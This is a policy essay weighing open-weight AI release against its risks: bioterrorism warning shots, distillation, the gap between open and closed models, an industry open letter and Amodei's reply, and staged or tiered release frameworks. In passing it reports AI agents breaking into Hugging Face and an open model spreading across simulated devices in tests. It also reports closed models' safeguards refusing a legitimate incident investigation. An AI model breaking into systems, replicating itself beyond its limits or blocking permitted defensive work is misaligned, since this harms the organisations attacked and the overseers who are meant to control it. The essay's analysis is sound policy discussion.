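Fast progress also makes a warning less likely. Alexander is counting on one arriving after AI has doubled the effectiveness of bioterrorism but before it has multiplied it a thousandfold, about nine doublings later. Those doublings would take three years if effectiveness doubled every four months, as the length of tasks AI can complete has recently done, or nine months if it doubled every month. The table shows the chance that nobody makes a serious attempt during that period, assuming that attempts occur at random and at a constant rate. The rates are invented.

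| Serious attempts | Chance of no warning in three years | Chance of no warning in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 5% | 47% |
| One every five years | 55% | 86% |

Alexander's argument is reassuring only in the top left corner. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would help keep the world in that corner but would also create more chances for an attempt to succeed.

Even an early attack may not be small. Anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person, so an attack with either could kill a few people and serve as a warning. A contagious virus might infect almost nobody or start a pandemic, with little in between. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern. Greenblatt adds that widely reported early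 incidents could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

The reaction also has to come before the truly dangerous weights are public, because a ban that stops future releases can't recall weights that have already been released.

Events in the summer of 2026 were a modest test of how governments react to a warning, though this one came from closed labs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Within weeks, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed a petition asking Washington to develop international tools for slowing AI down, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The Trump administration was close to announcing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. Some American officials were also reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open models. Dario Amodei, writing on Anthropic's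 website, points out that such a ban would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

People paid attention quickly, as Alexander would predict, but the response was weak and partly aimed at something else. Nobody died in these incidents, and governments might act much more forcefully after an attack that killed people. Relying on a warning shot is still risky, because the clearest recent one led mainly to petitions and voluntary measures.

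### Copying, catching up and hurrying

Open release can also make the labs' systems more dangerous. Published weights reveal a model's architecture, and outsiders can sometimes infer other details of its training. Greenblatt thinks a release is harmful if it reveals important methods that leading developers don't already know, though he says most AI companies leak so much that this is seldom the deciding factor. Outsiders who use open models for safety research can also use them to make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad overall.

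Open release also gives strong models to organisations that couldn't have built them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gives the example of North Korea, which probably can't train a leading model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one on a large scale. An EA Forum post, *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, also treats a state like North Korea becoming able to kill billions as one of the more central risks. The post gives less weight to misaligned open models spreading across the internet, because they wouldn't gain much power that way and AI systems inside influential institutions would be in a much better position to seize it.

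Another reassurance in that post was that open models trailed by a year or two, which left time to evaluate dangers and prepare. The gap is now much smaller. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put it at perhaps three to five months.

A smaller gap between open and closed models puts commercial pressure on the labs. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones, and suggests that building the smartest model may no longer be enough to win. A lab in that position has a reason to release its next model sooner and test it less. It also has less reason to restrict a new model for safety. The newsletter post *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that when open models were at least six months behind, it made sense for a closed lab to restrict a new model for two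 months while defenders repaired their software. If an open model with the same abilities might appear almost at once, the lab still gives up revenue by restricting its own, but the public gets less protection.

Greenblatt mentions, as a more speculative possibility, that competition from open models might instead slow progress by reducing the biggest companies' profits, and therefore the investment they attract. A lab with less money might train smaller models, or it might cut its safety staff first.

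Under the earlier formula for the developer's values, which uses invented numbers, a fall of one percentage point in the chance that alignment works raises the danger from a system capable of taking over by about half a percentage point. If a lab's system had a one-in-ten chance of being that capable, the increase in risk would be about 25 times the reduction in risk needed to justify a year of open release in Greenblatt's calculation. A little extra haste at one lab could therefore cancel out the benefit of a lot of outside research.

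The labs' progress may also add to the risk from open models, because developers can train a model partly on the outputs of a better one. This technique, called distillation, takes far less computing power than starting from scratch. Amodei says that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders. If he is right, much of the ability of the open models that an ideologue can download comes from the labs, so slowing the labs would also slow progress in the best open models.

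### Who controls AI, and who can use it for defence

Many supporters of open models worry more about a few companies controlling AI than about these risks. Alexander says that open weights could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides about prices or permitted topics.

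Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that had signed by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after a delay, OpenAI. Google also signed, but Anthropic did not. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many independent teams can find and repair flaws. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

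OpenAI's signature is surprising because, two days before the date on the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers.

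Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether weights are open, because a state may train the most dangerous model in secret. His secondary fear is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones.

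He supports keeping advanced chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo safety testing before release. He doubts the letter's claim that openness helps defenders. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

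The practical disagreement may be larger than the polite wording suggests. Alexander calls Anthropic's support for models without dangerous capabilities ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A testing rule that stopped every such model would in effect ban leading open models. Testing before release would also miss systems that a lab uses only internally.

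The letter's argument about transparency has a similar gap. Thousands of people can study an open model, but they can't see from it what an unreleased model is doing inside OpenAI. Their findings help reduce the risk from the labs only if the two models share flaws.

Hugging Face's response to the attack is the best example of an open model helping a defender. The company first asked commercial closed models to analyse the attackers' activity, sending them large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company. The model helped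 analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

The episode shows a real benefit of open release, but closed developers could match part of it by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A closed service would find it harder to offer the privacy of running a model locally, and a small company under attack may not have time to apply for approval.

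Open models are probably a better check on concentrated power when it grows through gradual dependence than when it comes from a sudden takeover. A hospital that runs its own model can keep using it if a supplier raises the price. But if a lab had a system capable of seizing power, people with models several months older and far fewer computers would struggle to stop it. Openness also spreads power to states. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

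### When release stops being worth it

Greenblatt thinks his case for release probably fails once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or once they can replicate and adapt autonomously. He also thinks release would probably be bad once models could greatly speed up research into new biological weapons, though he is less certain of this.

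In 2025 Greenblatt expected that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models that met his thresholds anyway. He was optimistic about how soon they would have to decide. The open GLM-5.2 has already spread across unlocked simulated devices in Anthropic's tests, but the tests didn't show that it could survive determined opposition, so it may not meet his threshold for this ability. The research threshold is harder to check from outside, because a developer would have to estimate how fast its work would have gone without the model.

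Other proposals fall between releasing a model and keeping it closed. Özcan and colleagues recommend that models be released more openly the safer they have been shown to be. Most models could stay open, while only vetted researchers could download the more dangerous ones, much as medical databases like the UK Biobank restrict access to their records. Other users could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The most dangerous models might not be safe to share at any level.

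*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the company behind the open model Inkling, proposes releasing models in stages. A few defenders get access first, then the public gets a monitored service, and the developer publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. Between those steps, customers can fine-tune the model on the company's computers, which gives them many of the benefits of an open model while the company can still cut them off. For Inkling itself, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether release would add to the danger from existing open models. Its own tests, assessments by four outside organisations and an experiment in removing the model's refusals showed no material increase. A marginal-risk test like this can approve each of many similar models while the total danger grows.

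Staged release works best in software, where a few weeks of early access can lead to useful fixes. It helps much less in biology if Amodei is right that defences take years. Staged release also depends on rival developers taking similar care. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 DeepSeek freely published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks than Opus 4, which Anthropic had worried might help with weapons.

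A 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues divides models into three zones. Developers can openly publish a green model, because its risk is broadly acceptable even after other people modify it. They should stage or restrict the release of a yellow model, and not publish a red one until they have re-evaluated it. The limits between zones depend on what a model can do, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be green in a world with good vaccines and secure software but red in a world without them.

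Greenblatt's argument and the framework could easily lead to different decisions about a model that helps amateurs make bioweapons. He would tolerate its release to reduce takeover risk, whereas the framework would probably restrict it. They might lead to the same decision about a model that could replicate by itself. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks, but they adopt the "red lines" of an earlier framework, which do cover it. Greenblatt compares the deaths a release might cause with its effect on the danger from closed labs. Tse and colleagues don't make that comparison, and the two tiered proposals don't include it either.

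All these authors see some promise in removing dangerous material from the training data. Thinking Machines explains that much dangerous biology depends on specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. Tse and colleagues report that models trained without such documents resist later harmful fine-tuning much better than models whose developers try to remove the knowledge after training, and do as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the filtered model the missing documents, and a more capable model might work out some of what they contained.

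Greenblatt guesses that filtering or similar methods could cut the biological risk by a factor of two or three. That would lower his estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year to between about 33,000 and 50,000. He thinks better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of AI ability, but not once AI can help design new weapons.

Filtering is less promising for the abilities behind his other two thresholds. To speed up AI research or copy itself to new machines, a model relies largely on programming and computer administration, which most customers also want. A developer could remove virology and still have a product to sell, but most customers would have little use for a model that couldn't program or manage a server.
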